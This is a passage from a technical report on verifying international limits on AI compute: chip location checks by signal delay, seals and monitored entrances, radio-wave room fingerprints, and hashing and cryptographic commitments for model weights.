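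*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical outline with no named author, proposes linking these certificates to a registry of each chip's owner and expected location. One weakness it describes is that most AI chips can't run the exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server has to do it for them. That processor should pass on only messages that the AI chip has signed, and it must not be able to copy the key.

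The signature proves only that something with access to the key has answered, so a dishonest server could forward the random number to a chip in another building and return that chip's answer. An inspector could test for this by disconnecting the server from outside networks, or by cutting power to one chip and checking that answers signed with its key stop.

Older chips are another difficulty. Nvidia says the cryptographic check in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service, works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of chips proving their identity on the older H100, so the H100's exclusion seems to be a limit of the service rather than the chip. For chips without a usable key, inspectors would have to rely on serial numbers, physical examination and a test program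 that confirms the chip's speed.

### Seals, cameras and monitored entrances

A count of chips can no longer be relied on once a chip could have left unseen. Nuclear inspectors use seals and surveillance to keep their earlier measurements valid, so they don't have to measure everything again at each visit.

A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, but doesn't keep it shut against force. The IAEA's traditional metal seal is a small cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Technicians record the random marks inside the cap before inspectors attach it, and check them again when the cap comes back. To hide that it had cut the wire, a host would have to replace the seal and reproduce those marks.

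Seals work best on objects that nobody needs to touch, such as stored nuclear fuel, but chips in use need repairs. If 1% fail each year, staff at a site with 100,000 chips will replace about 1,000, or nearly three a day, and each repair will break a seal. Repairs also give the host a plausible reason to remove chips. The verifier could keep failed chips in a sealed store until an inspector has identified them. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design and manufacture, so the verifier cannot yet buy a seal for a working rack.

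Cameras record the movements that seals can't prevent. A camera above the loading door can show that six servers left, but not which chips they contained, so the verifier has to match the recording to the removal records and check serial numbers. Radio monitoring of a closed room could show when someone has opened it or moved equipment inside it.

The best-known example of monitoring an entrance comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. A plant at Votkinsk, in the Ural region, had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and went on making the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived there and checked what left the plant, later using an X-ray machine. Soviet inspectors did the same at a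 plant in Magna, Utah. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009 under a later treaty.

The inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile stage. But a person can carry several AI chips in a rucksack, so a data centre's verifier would have to watch the staff entrance as well as the loading door. Detectors at a nuclear site can pick up radiation from plutonium, but a chip that is switched off emits nothing distinctive. Monitoring the loading door is still worthwhile because large numbers of chips are hard to remove by hand. At eight chips per server, 1,000 chips fill 125 servers, which are heavy enough to need a lorry.

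### What nuclear accounting found and missed

States that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and international inspectors check those declarations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed this system and the systems for verifying limits on American and Russian weapons and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used version of each had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at a serious violation. That record is encouraging, but it can't include violations that nobody discovered.

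Before the 1990s, international nuclear inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while under inspection, and governments responded by greatly strengthening the system. An accurate inventory of declared chips would have the same gap, because a host could pass every count and keep a second, undeclared stock elsewhere.

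One way to look for a second stock is to compare the number of chips produced worldwide with the number declared or scrapped. If manufacturers have shipped a million chips and hosts have declared or scrapped 940,000, the other 60,000 are unaccounted for. This comparison requires complete production records from every manufacturer, including Chinese ones such as Huawei, and records for chips sold before the agreement, many of which have changed hands. Even then, it shows how many chips are missing but not where they are.

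Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect. A plant that processes uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid has to measure it, and measurement errors leave a small discrepancy even when nobody has taken anything. Chips are separate objects, so the count should match the records exactly, and a persistent shortage of 64 chips needs an explanation. But chips are in constant commercial use, and owners replace them within a few years.

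Baker roughly estimates that if the rules covered only large-scale AI development in data centres, the direct cost of inspecting chips would be similar to or below what states accept for nuclear non-proliferation. The estimate depends on methods for checking chips securely and privately that researchers have yet to develop. He recommends starting with a limited system and expanding it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

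### Locating a chip by signal delay

Between inspections, a verifier can check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to return. A signal can't travel faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark.

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The limit is therefore

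maximum distance = one-way travel time in ms × 200 km

Suppose a host declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore, and the answer comes back after 5 ms. Half of that is 2.5 ms, so the chip is at most 500 km away. Hainan, an island in southern China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal through fibre would take almost 20 ms to get there and back. The host can't make a chip in Hainan seem to be in Kuala Lumpur, because delaying the answer only makes a chip seem farther away.

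A long delay proves much less, because the data may have taken an indirect route. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how data sent from Moscow to New York might pass through Stockholm twice, with a detour to Munich, and travel 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. The upper limit on distance would then be almost 50% above the true distance. Using several landmarks helps because each gives a circle that must contain the chip, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

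The main alternative is the Global Positioning System (GPS), which can be accurate to about 3 m. But GPS signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and IAPS cites an experiment in which researchers faked them with equipment costing about $200. A signal-delay system needs no new hardware on the chips. IAPS estimates that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

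### How accurate the location is

Estimates of location accuracy vary with the method and the number of landmarks. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km. The unsigned outline *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites tests that were accurate to about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and to a similar distance in the United States with 450. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, of about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

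The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the American bill on chip tracking, gives a median location error of about 60 miles (97 km) and says this is enough to identify a chip's country almost perfectly. That claim is reasonable for a chip in the middle of a large country but too optimistic near borders. Half of all errors are larger than the median, and Gdańsk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad.

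Improving accuracy partly reduces security. To allow for ordinary detours, landmarks can time signals to one another and estimate how far a signal usually travels in a given time. The outline proposes using a distance that about 95% of these measurements don't exceed. If this calibration gave 1,200 km for a one-way time of 10 ms, a host with its own straight cable could place a chip almost 2,000 km away and still appear to be within the limit. Microwave or satellite links can carry signals even faster than light travels in fibre. No signal can exceed a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per ms, but this limit makes the circles so large that many honest hosts can't prove where their chips are. IAPS thinks this could happen in more than half of cases.

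A host that extracts the key from a chip can defeat the method without a fast cable, because a computer in Kuala Lumpur can then answer for the chip while the chip runs in China. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem.

When checking whether a chip has moved, the change in its reply delay can be more useful than its estimated position. Suppose a chip's fastest reply takes 6 ms for several months and then 9 ms. The extra 1.5 ms in each direction is equivalent to 300 km of fibre. IAPS notes that the chip may have moved, but that a change in the network could have the same effect. Comparing it with other chips at the site helps to distinguish the two. If every chip slows down by the same amount, a new network route is likely. If only 64 chips do, the verifier should ask to see them. Short moves are harder to detect, because 10 km adds only 0.1 ms to the round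 trip at fibre speed, which ordinary network variation can easily hide.

The outline suggests taking the fastest of about 20 measurements, because congestion can only slow a reply. It also suggests raising an alarm only if suspicious readings persist for hours or days. A chip that doesn't answer at all may be broken, disconnected or being moved to another country, so the verifier needs a deadline for replies and the right to inspect chips that miss it.

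### Why a location does not prove use

A chip can stay in its declared rack while its user changes. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, whose location would be the same whether it provided cloud services for an American company or belonged to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The unsigned outline likewise states that its system cannot detect remote use of chips in permitted countries.

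To check an agreement that limits where chips may be, a verifier needs to know where they are. Tech Policy Press's conclusion that tracking locations is a mirage therefore goes too far for this kind of agreement. For a rule about who may train a model or how large the model may be, the verifier also needs customer records and measurements of the work the chips do.

The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, shows the limits of counting chips. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed over suspected diversion of chips, and it denies wrongdoing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs there. Even a perfect count would establish only where the chips were at that time,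 not who was using them or whether they were moved later.

### Chip tracking in American law and Nvidia's service

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve the Chip Security Act, the American bill against chip smuggling, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill, Eastland reports, citing unnamed sources. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet passed this one.

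The bill may not lead to tracking by signal delay, because the March version lets the Commerce Department choose instead the periodic audits that Rehman criticised. Eastland's sources say the text has changed little since. An exporter might therefore be able to comply by doing an occasional stocktake. The March version gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says that Nvidia representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, but put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) attributes his account to MIT Technology Review and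 says that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* supports the view that tracking is feasible, quoting a former Intel engineer who expects a firmware update to be enough.

Nvidia's decision to extend Fleet Intelligence weakens the argument that approximate tracking is impossible. In November, Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to use the service if they wanted official partner status, before it announced the wider requirement of 30 November. The wider requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, and the tool is free, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

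The service doesn't yet provide independent verification. Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every user, according to Tom's Hardware. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, says the service is about as accurate as looking up an internet address, which often identifies only the city or region. Voltgrid News notes that no outside party has checked Nvidia's figure for the number of GPUs covered, and that Nvidia hasn't said which chip models the new requirement includes or what happens to a company that refuses.

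## Radio-wave fingerprints of rooms and equipment

After inspectors have counted the chips in a storeroom and left, the host could remove some. A radio fingerprint can show from a distance whether the contents have moved. An antenna in the room sends out radio waves, which bounce off the walls and the contents before they reach a second antenna. The second antenna receives the sum of these echoes, so moving anything that reflects the waves changes the signal.

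Researchers developed the method for nuclear arms control. About 70% of the world's nuclear warheads are in storage, where satellites can't see them and existing agreements don't cover them. *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way for inspectors to visit such a store once and then check remotely that it remains undisturbed. The researchers tested the method in a steel container and named data centres among its other possible uses.

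### The container experiment

The container was 6 m long, a little over 2 m wide and high, and held empty steel drums. Tobisch and colleagues installed a frame with two antennas and 20 small aluminium mirrors. The antennas sat on opposite sides of a metal-plated cube, which blocked the direct path between them. A motor could turn each mirror through a full circle in 200 steps.

A challenge is a set of 20 mirror positions. The response is the set of signal strengths at 100 evenly spaced frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz (GHz), which correspond to wavelengths from 10 down to 3.3 cm. Turning the mirrors redirects the echoes, so each challenge produces a different response from the same room. Measuring many frequencies adds information because echoes that reinforce one another at one frequency may cancel at another.

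During the visit, the verifier installs the equipment, seals the room, picks a large number of challenges at random and records the response to each. This list must stay secret from the host. After leaving, the verifier sends the host one challenge at a time. The host must set the mirrors, measure the response and send it back within a short agreed time. If the host's response is close enough to the recorded one, the verifier accepts it and deletes that challenge from the list, because the host now knows the answer.

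To measure how close two responses a and b are, Tobisch and colleagues use the Euclidean distance:

d(a, b) = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

The sum runs over the 100 frequencies. If there were only three, with a stored response of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40 and a new one of 0.53, 0.16 and 0.40, the distance between the two responses would be √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0²) = 0.05.

Even in an undisturbed room, measurement noise and changes in temperature and humidity keep the distance above zero. The researchers therefore repeated the challenges over four weeks. Responses to any one challenge stayed much closer together than responses to different challenges, so the fingerprint was stable enough to recognise.

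### Why the verifier need not trust the host's sensor

A host that controls a security camera might replace the live pictures with a recording. Signing the pictures with a secret key helps only if the host can't extract the key. Tobisch and colleagues' method avoids this problem because the correct answer depends on the room itself. A host that tampers with the receiver still has to produce 100 numbers it doesn't know, and the only practical way to get them is to measure the undisturbed room.

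Princeton University's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons Stockpiles With Radio Waves* explains that, without the mirrors, the host could record the fingerprint once and send that recording instead of a new measurement. The mirrors prevent this by making each recording valid only for the challenge for which the host made it.

The verifier still has to protect the secret list. If the electronics left in the room logged the challenges used during the visit, a host that read the log would know which responses to save before opening the room.

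The host might also make a change and reverse it between two challenges. Tobisch and colleagues suggest sending challenges perhaps a minute apart and mixing in fake ones that aren't on the secret list. The verifier can't check the responses to the fake challenges, but the host can't tell which ones are fake.

The fake challenges greatly reduce the recording needed. One challenge a minute adds up to 525,600 a year. Each takes about 0.4 seconds to set and measure, so recording them all in advance would take 58 hours. If only one challenge in ten is real, picked at random, the recording takes less than six hours, but the chance of catching a short intrusion is lower. A host that disturbs the room for ten minutes receives ten challenges, and the chance that all ten are fake is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the disturbance lasts an hour, the chance that every challenge is fake falls to about 0.2%.

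### The smallest change the container test detected

To measure the system's sensitivity, the researchers put one drum on a sliding table and moved it in quarter-millimetre steps, measuring the response to 100 challenges at each step. After about 1 mm, the average distance from the original responses was more than three standard deviations above the mean for an undisturbed room.

The average response crosses the threshold at a displacement of 1 mm, so some responses at that displacement still fall below it. If the responses are spread evenly around the average, a single challenge would miss about half of all 1 mm movements. Sending several challenges would catch more of them.

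The threshold also produces false alarms. If the variation in an undisturbed room follows a normal distribution, about 0.13% of responses exceed three standard deviations. A verifier who checks one response a minute would get about two false alarms a day. Repeating the challenge would identify a false alarm caused by random noise, but not one caused by a warm afternoon, because the heat would shift the second response in the same way.

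Steel blocks radio waves, so the fingerprint depends on the outside of the drums, not their contents. The same applies to chips in a closed metal server case. A host could in principle empty a case and put it back, but would have to do so between two real challenges and return everything to within about a millimetre of its old position.

### How a host might imitate the room

A host that could predict the responses could empty the room and keep answering challenges. Recording every possible response in advance would take about 15 billion years, at 0.4 seconds each. A mirror has to turn by 44 degrees before the change is reliably detectable, so each mirror has about eight distinct positions. With 20 mirrors, that gives 8²⁰, or roughly 10¹⁸, distinct challenges.

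Building an identical room is also difficult, and the verifier can make it harder by bringing in irregularly shaped objects, such as balls of crumpled aluminium foil. Simulating the container accurately would require solving for about a trillion unknowns within a few seconds. According to Tobisch and colleagues, that was about a thousand times larger than the largest such simulations run on supercomputers.

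Machine learning is the more serious threat. The host can measure real responses while the room is still intact and train a neural network to predict the rest. Tobisch and colleagues tried this with up to 1.28 million examples, but their best network could not imitate a room with 16 to 20 mirrors after training on about a million. Its errors shrank steadily as the number of examples grew. By extrapolating, the team estimated that the average error would fall below the alarm threshold after about 3 million examples with 16 mirrors (two weeks of continuous measurement) and about 11 million with 20 mirrors (eight weeks).

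Eight weeks is short for an arms-control agreement, which may last for years. The host owns the room and could run challenges day and night as soon as the verifier leaves, though not in parallel, because there is only one room. Tobisch and colleagues recommend choosing the number of mirrors to suit the security required, as with the length of a cryptographic key. Their two extrapolated figures imply that the number of examples needed to imitate the room grows with roughly the sixth power of the number of mirrors. If that trend continued, imitating a room with 40 mirrors would take about 64 times as long as one with 20, or almost ten years. A better learning method could shorten this considerably. A network that needed only a tenth as many examples would imitate the 20-mirror room in six days.

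The verifier could also install slower motors. If each measurement took 4 seconds instead of 0.4, the host would need 80 weeks instead of eight. But the verifier's own recording would also take longer, 58 hours instead of six in the example with one real challenge in ten.

### Anti-tamper radio inside a server

In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) used the same physics to protect a single computer from an intruder who opens or drills into the case to read secret data from the circuits. Two antennas inside the metal case continuously measure the radio signal, and if it changes too much, the computer deletes its secrets. Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2022) notes that the method can protect an entire system, while conventional methods protect only individual components and cost more.

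The researchers simulated intrusions with a robot that lowered metal needles through small holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was at least 16 mm deep. In a test with a slightly thicker needle, the first 10 mm of insertion hardly registered, because the waves are weak close to a metal wall. The system is therefore less sensitive to intrusions that stay near the edge of the case.

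Radio-wave fingerprinting is harder in a working server than in an empty box. The server's parts absorb and block the waves, so the signal dies away sooner and passes any given spot fewer times, and its fans move. When the researchers switched on a Dell server, the response changed sharply as the fans started, then stayed fairly stable until the server's state changed again. A baseline taken with the server off would therefore trigger an alarm as soon as someone turned the server on.

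They then ran the server for ten days, alternating the load on its processors between 0 and 100% about every three hours. This changed the processor temperature by more than 20 °C, and the radio signal rose and fell with it. Throughout the test, the robot kept inserting a needle 1 mm thick to a depth of 40 mm.

To compare two responses, Staat and colleagues calculate a normalised difference at each of 500 frequencies and take the average. If the signal strength is a in the baseline and b in the new response, the difference at one frequency is

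1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

This is 0 if the strengths are equal and approaches 1 if they are very different. A fall from 1 to 0.5 gives 0.2, and so does a fall from 0.01 to 0.005. Frequencies with a weak signal therefore count as much as those with a strong one, whereas the strong ones would dominate a Euclidean distance.

The changing load affected some frequencies far more than others. Before the test, the researchers recorded 300 responses from the untouched server under random loads and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most. This made the needle's effect easier to distinguish from that of ordinary operation, and required no examples of intrusions.

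The researchers set the threshold so that no ordinary response raised an alarm, and the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes. When they replaced their laboratory instrument with radio chips costing less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108. They chose the threshold using the same ten days of data, so a threshold fixed in advance might have produced some false alarms.

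The count of 117 holes also leaves out those in a part of the server that the antennas barely covered. A needle could enter the case through 170 holes. If the other 53 count as misses, the system detected intrusions at only about two-thirds of the 170. Staat and colleagues suggest adding antennas where the barely covered part matters.

In 2025, researchers added a reconfigurable surface to anti-tamper radio. The surface is a panel of many small elements that can electronically change how they reflect radio waves, much as the mirrors do mechanically. They found that it made the system more sensitive and less easily disturbed by moving fans.

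Anti-tamper radio protects a computer's owner from outsiders. In its current form, it is not suitable for checking an agreement on AI, where the owner may be the one making the change. A host that controls the monitor could switch off the alarm or, because the 2021 system has no secret challenges, send the verifier an old recording. A reconfigurable surface might supply such challenges if the verifier chose its settings.

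### Whether a fingerprint can show what changed and where

When Tobisch and colleagues moved the drum by about 7.5 mm, the signal changed as much as when they took the drum out of the container. A verifier can't tell from the size of such a change whether somebody has bumped into a drum or stolen it.

The wavelength explains why, as it does for radar coherence. It is 5 cm at 6 GHz, so moving the drum 7.5 mm away delays an echo that bounces straight back by 30% of a cycle, and waves that hit the drum several times shift by more. The drum's echoes then add up to a signal that bears little relation to the original. Removing the drum also replaces those echoes with unrelated ones, so it can't change the response much more than moving the drum does. The measured distance between responses peaks at 7.5 mm of movement and then dips, so a larger movement can produce a smaller signal.

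The size of the signal also doesn't reliably indicate location. In the server, the same needle caused consistently larger changes at some holes than at others, so a thin needle at a sensitive spot could look like a thick one at an insensitive spot.

Knowing how the response changed at every frequency might help more. However, Staat and colleagues doubt that anyone could calculate exactly how the contents of a case produce the radio signal, or work back from the signal to the contents. They see this as an advantage, because an intruder can't work out how to rearrange the contents to cancel the intrusion's effect on the signal. But it also suggests that it would be hard to work out from the response where a change happened.

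An experiment with a smaller metal box shows that this argument is overstated. In *Deeply Sub-Wavelength Localization with Reverberation-Coded-Aperture* (del Hougne, Gigan and del Hougne, 2021), a metal cube 4.5 cm wide moved around a circular track inside the box. Two ordinary Wi-Fi antennas measured the signal strength at one frequency while a small programmable surface switched between 100 settings. A neural network trained on 100 known positions of the cube could locate it to within 1/76 of a wavelength, or about 1.6 mm. The training positions were about 5.6 mm apart, so the network had learned to estimate the positions in between.

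Complexity made the cube easier to locate. The error was smallest when the top of the box was closed, which kept the waves bouncing around longest. In a simulation using a single frequency and the same signal-to-noise ratio throughout, the average error was 1.12 wavelengths with no box around the object, 0.53 in an echoing box and 0.26 in one with longer echoes. A wave that passes an object many times picks up more information about the object's position. The network could extract this information without the kind of exact calculation that Staat and colleagues ruled out.

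Movement elsewhere in the room need not prevent localisation either. Del Hougne (2020), in *Robust Position Sensing with Wave Fingerprints in Dynamic Complex Environments*, found that this movement reduces the information in each measurement, but that more measurements can fully compensate.

The cube was easy to locate mainly because the object and its track were fixed in advance and the network had been trained on 100 labelled examples. A verifier investigating an alarm doesn't know which or how many objects have moved, or whether any are missing.

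Forging responses and locating changes therefore both depend on enough examples, but of different kinds. The host needs examples of many mirror settings in one unchanged room to forge responses, and it can collect these automatically. To locate a change, the verifier needs examples of many different changes, and somebody has to make each one by hand in the host's room. So a fingerprint can be hard to forge and still show where a change happened when the possible changes are few and known in advance. This conclusion is an inference from the experiments, since neither Tobisch and colleagues nor del Hougne and colleagues compare the two tasks.

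Suppose a sealed store holds 50 crates of chips. Before leaving, the verifier could have each crate removed and put back in turn, and catalogue the responses to 100 challenges while it was missing. This would take about 33 minutes of measurement, plus the time to move the crates. If an alarm came later, the verifier would repeat those challenges and look for the removal that best matched the new responses. The host could defeat this by taking two crates, because the catalogue covers only single removals. Extending it would mean measuring 1,225 possible pairs, and 19,600 possible sets of three. The host could also take one crate and push another a centimetre to the side, which would alter the echoes so much that the responses might match nothing in the catalogue. Preparing the catalogue is awkward too, because a crate put back 2 mm out of place changes the baseline.

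Radar locates objects without any such examples, by timing echoes. Radio waves travel 30 cm in a nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 20 nanoseconds has covered 6 m and comes from an object 3 m away. This only works if the wave goes straight there and back. In a steel container, an echo that has covered 6 m may have bounced off several drums and a wall. The early echoes can still be useful, but the late ones, which make the fingerprint so sensitive, don't correspond to a single distance.

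A simpler way to locate a change is to divide the store into separate metal compartments, each with its own fingerprint. The alarm then shows which compartment to open, even if nobody can interpret the signal within it. One system per server would narrow the search to about eight chips, but false alarms add up, as they do with rack meters. A site with 100,000 chips would have 12,500 of these servers. If each raised a false alarm every 1,000 days, the verifier would receive 12 or 13 a day.

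The host may also prefer compartments to a method that locates objects precisely. A verifier who could turn the fingerprint of a whole hall into a map would learn the equipment's layout, which the host may want to keep secret.

### From a container to a data centre

Neither Tobisch and colleagues nor Staat and colleagues tested their system in a working data centre. The container held empty drums, and nobody disturbed it during the four-week test. The server test covered one machine for ten days.

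A data hall would be harder to monitor than either. Thousands of fans run at changing speeds, and any repair moves a server by far more than a millimetre. A hall 50 m by 30 m with a 5 m ceiling has about 270 times the volume of the container, so a single server would affect a much smaller share of the echoes than a drum did. The equipment would also absorb much of the signal. In tests by Staat and colleagues, echoes faded about as quickly in the server as in a box lined with radio-absorbing material, and much faster than in an empty one.

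The verifier would also need new baselines as the equipment ages or the host makes legitimate changes. Staat and colleagues suggest updating the reference gradually to follow slow drift, but warn that this could enable new attacks. If a system triggers at 1 mm and the verifier accepts a new baseline every week, the host could move a crate half a millimetre a week without ever setting it off. The container method avoids this because the stored responses stay fixed, but the verifier must then visit again after every legitimate change to record a new list.

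Somebody could also alter the monitoring system while it is off during a power cut. Staat and colleagues suggest treating any loss of power as a possible intrusion and giving the system a backup battery.

Radio fingerprints therefore look more useful for chips in storage than for chips in use. If an agreement required a host to set aside 10,000 chips, they could sit in sealed steel containers like the one in Bochum. No fans would be running, and nobody would have a routine reason to go in. With one fingerprint per container, inspectors would know from an alarm which container to open and count, though not which chips had moved.

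## Comparing stored copies of model weights

A host can replace a model's weights without anyone entering the room, so sealing the door does not protect them. Because weights are files, a verifier with access to two copies, or to codes computed from them, can check whether they match.

### What a hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and the same file always gives the same code. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit code. If the code at a later check matches the baseline code, the two files are almost certainly identical, because nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

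A mismatch is much less informative than a match. Changing one bit of a 140-gigabyte (GB) file flips about half the bits of its hash, and so does retraining the model from scratch. The verifier therefore can't tell a trivial change from a complete replacement. The cause is also unclear. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya notes that it could be a hidden violation, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or an error in the checking software. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch and decide whether it came from technical error or malice.

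Saving the same weights in another format also raises an alarm. A weight of 0.5 takes two bytes as a 16-bit number and four bytes as a 32-bit number, so converting a model from 16 to 32 bits gives the file a new hash. Dividing the weights among 15 files instead of 30 also produces new hashes, because each hash covers a different stretch of data. The verifier can prevent both alarms by having software read the weights by name, put them in a fixed order and number format, and hash the result.

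Converting the weights to fewer bits is different because it rounds the values. A host may do this to run the model on fewer chips. The verifier could apply the same conversion to the approved weights on a trusted computer and compare the hashes, provided the conversion gives the same result every time.

### Finding a changed block with a Merkle tree

A single hash of the whole weight file can detect a change but not locate it. Hashing the file in blocks does both, and a Merkle tree arranges the block hashes so that the verifier has to compare only a few of them. Each leaf of the tree is the hash of a piece of data, and every other node is the hash of the nodes directly below it (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*).

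Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 GB. Software divides the file into 1,024 blocks and hashes each one. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 hashes. It repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. This takes 10 rounds in total, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

If one weight in block 700 changes, the hash of that block changes, and so does every hash above it, up to the root. The verifier finds that the root differs from the baseline, then compares the two hashes below it with their baseline values. The hash for blocks 0–511 matches but the hash for blocks 512–1,023 does not, so the change is in the second half. Nine more comparisons, each halving the range, narrow it down to block 700.

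Searching these 10 levels narrows the location of the change to a block of about 68 million weights. Smaller blocks give a more precise location with little extra work. With about a billion blocks of 65 weights each, the search takes 30 levels.

The search is short only if few blocks have changed. If the host inserts a few bytes near the start of the file, all the later data shifts and almost every block gets a new hash. Blocks should therefore start and end at the boundaries of the model's tensors, the tables of numbers that make up its layers.

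Even when blocks are well placed, ordinary retraining changes nearly all of them. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared published models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. All 291 tensors in Llama-3.1-8B changed, as did all but two small ones of the 339 in Qwen2.5-7B. A Merkle tree would show that almost everything had changed, but not which changes mattered.

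### Committing to weights without revealing them

A host may refuse to hand over its weights because they are valuable secrets. It can instead give the verifier a commitment, a code that it can later open by revealing the content. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a commitment must be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the content, and binding, meaning the host can't open it to different content.

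A plain hash binds the host to one set of weights but does not always hide which weights they are. If the verifier suspects that the host is using a publicly available model, it can hash that model and check whether the hashes match. The host can prevent this by hashing the weights together with a long random number and keeping the number secret until it opens the commitment.

With a Merkle tree, the verifier can check a single block of the file. The host hands over the block and the 10 neighbouring codes on the way to the root, and the verifier recalculates the root from them. Checking randomly chosen blocks is a good test of whether the host still has the committed file. Asking for the hash again would not test this, because a host could delete the file and keep the 32-byte code.

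Neither test shows which weights the host is running, because it could keep the approved weights on a disk for inspections and run a different model on its chips. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a customer who wants to know that a company still uses its certified model needs a proof that links the answers to the commitment. This would be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it.

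*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses such a proof to test a hidden model. The host commits to its weights before the verifier chooses the test texts, so the host can't adjust the model to suit the test. The host then proves the committed weights' score. Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, while checking it took less than half a second. These times cover only the main operations, not a complete model. The proof uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, and it does not establish how the host trained the model or which model serves its customers.

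A spot check of the calculation could take less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the host commits to all the intermediate values it calculated for an answer. The verifier picks a random path from the output back to the input and checks that each value on the path follows from the committed weights and the values before it. One path can miss an error elsewhere in the network, so the verifier may have to check many.

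Cankaya proposes recording what the chips do. Small devices on the data centre's network cables would capture the traffic and give the verifier only signed hashes of it. The verifier could later pick a random sample, and isolated computers would repeat that work to check whether the declared model could have produced the traffic. This requires continuous monitoring of the cables and the building, because the devices would miss anything a chip sent by another route. A verifier without such access has to rely on testing the model's outputs.

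### Weight snapshots recorded by chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips record the weights during training. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds part of the weights. At random moments that the host can't predict, the chip's built-in software would pause the work, copy that part to the host's storage and hash it. The chip would keep the hash in memory that only this software can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts.

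The hash of a fragment is useless on its own, so the host must also keep a training transcript, which contains the training data, the settings and checkpoints (full copies of the weights saved at intervals). When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the host must produce the matching fragment and a transcript that shows how training led to it. The checks would run on an isolated set of computers that both sides trust, to protect the host's secrets.

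As with a chip inventory, inspectors need only a sample. If a share q of the chips holds an incriminating snapshot, the chance that s randomly chosen chips include none of them is (1 − q)ˢ. Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every 10 days on average, so it has a 95% chance of taking at least one in 30 days. If a forbidden run uses 4,000 of a host's 100,000 chips for a year, q is 0.04 × 0.95, or 0.038, and the chance of catching it with 60 inspections is

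1 − (1 − 0.038)⁶⁰ ≈ 90%

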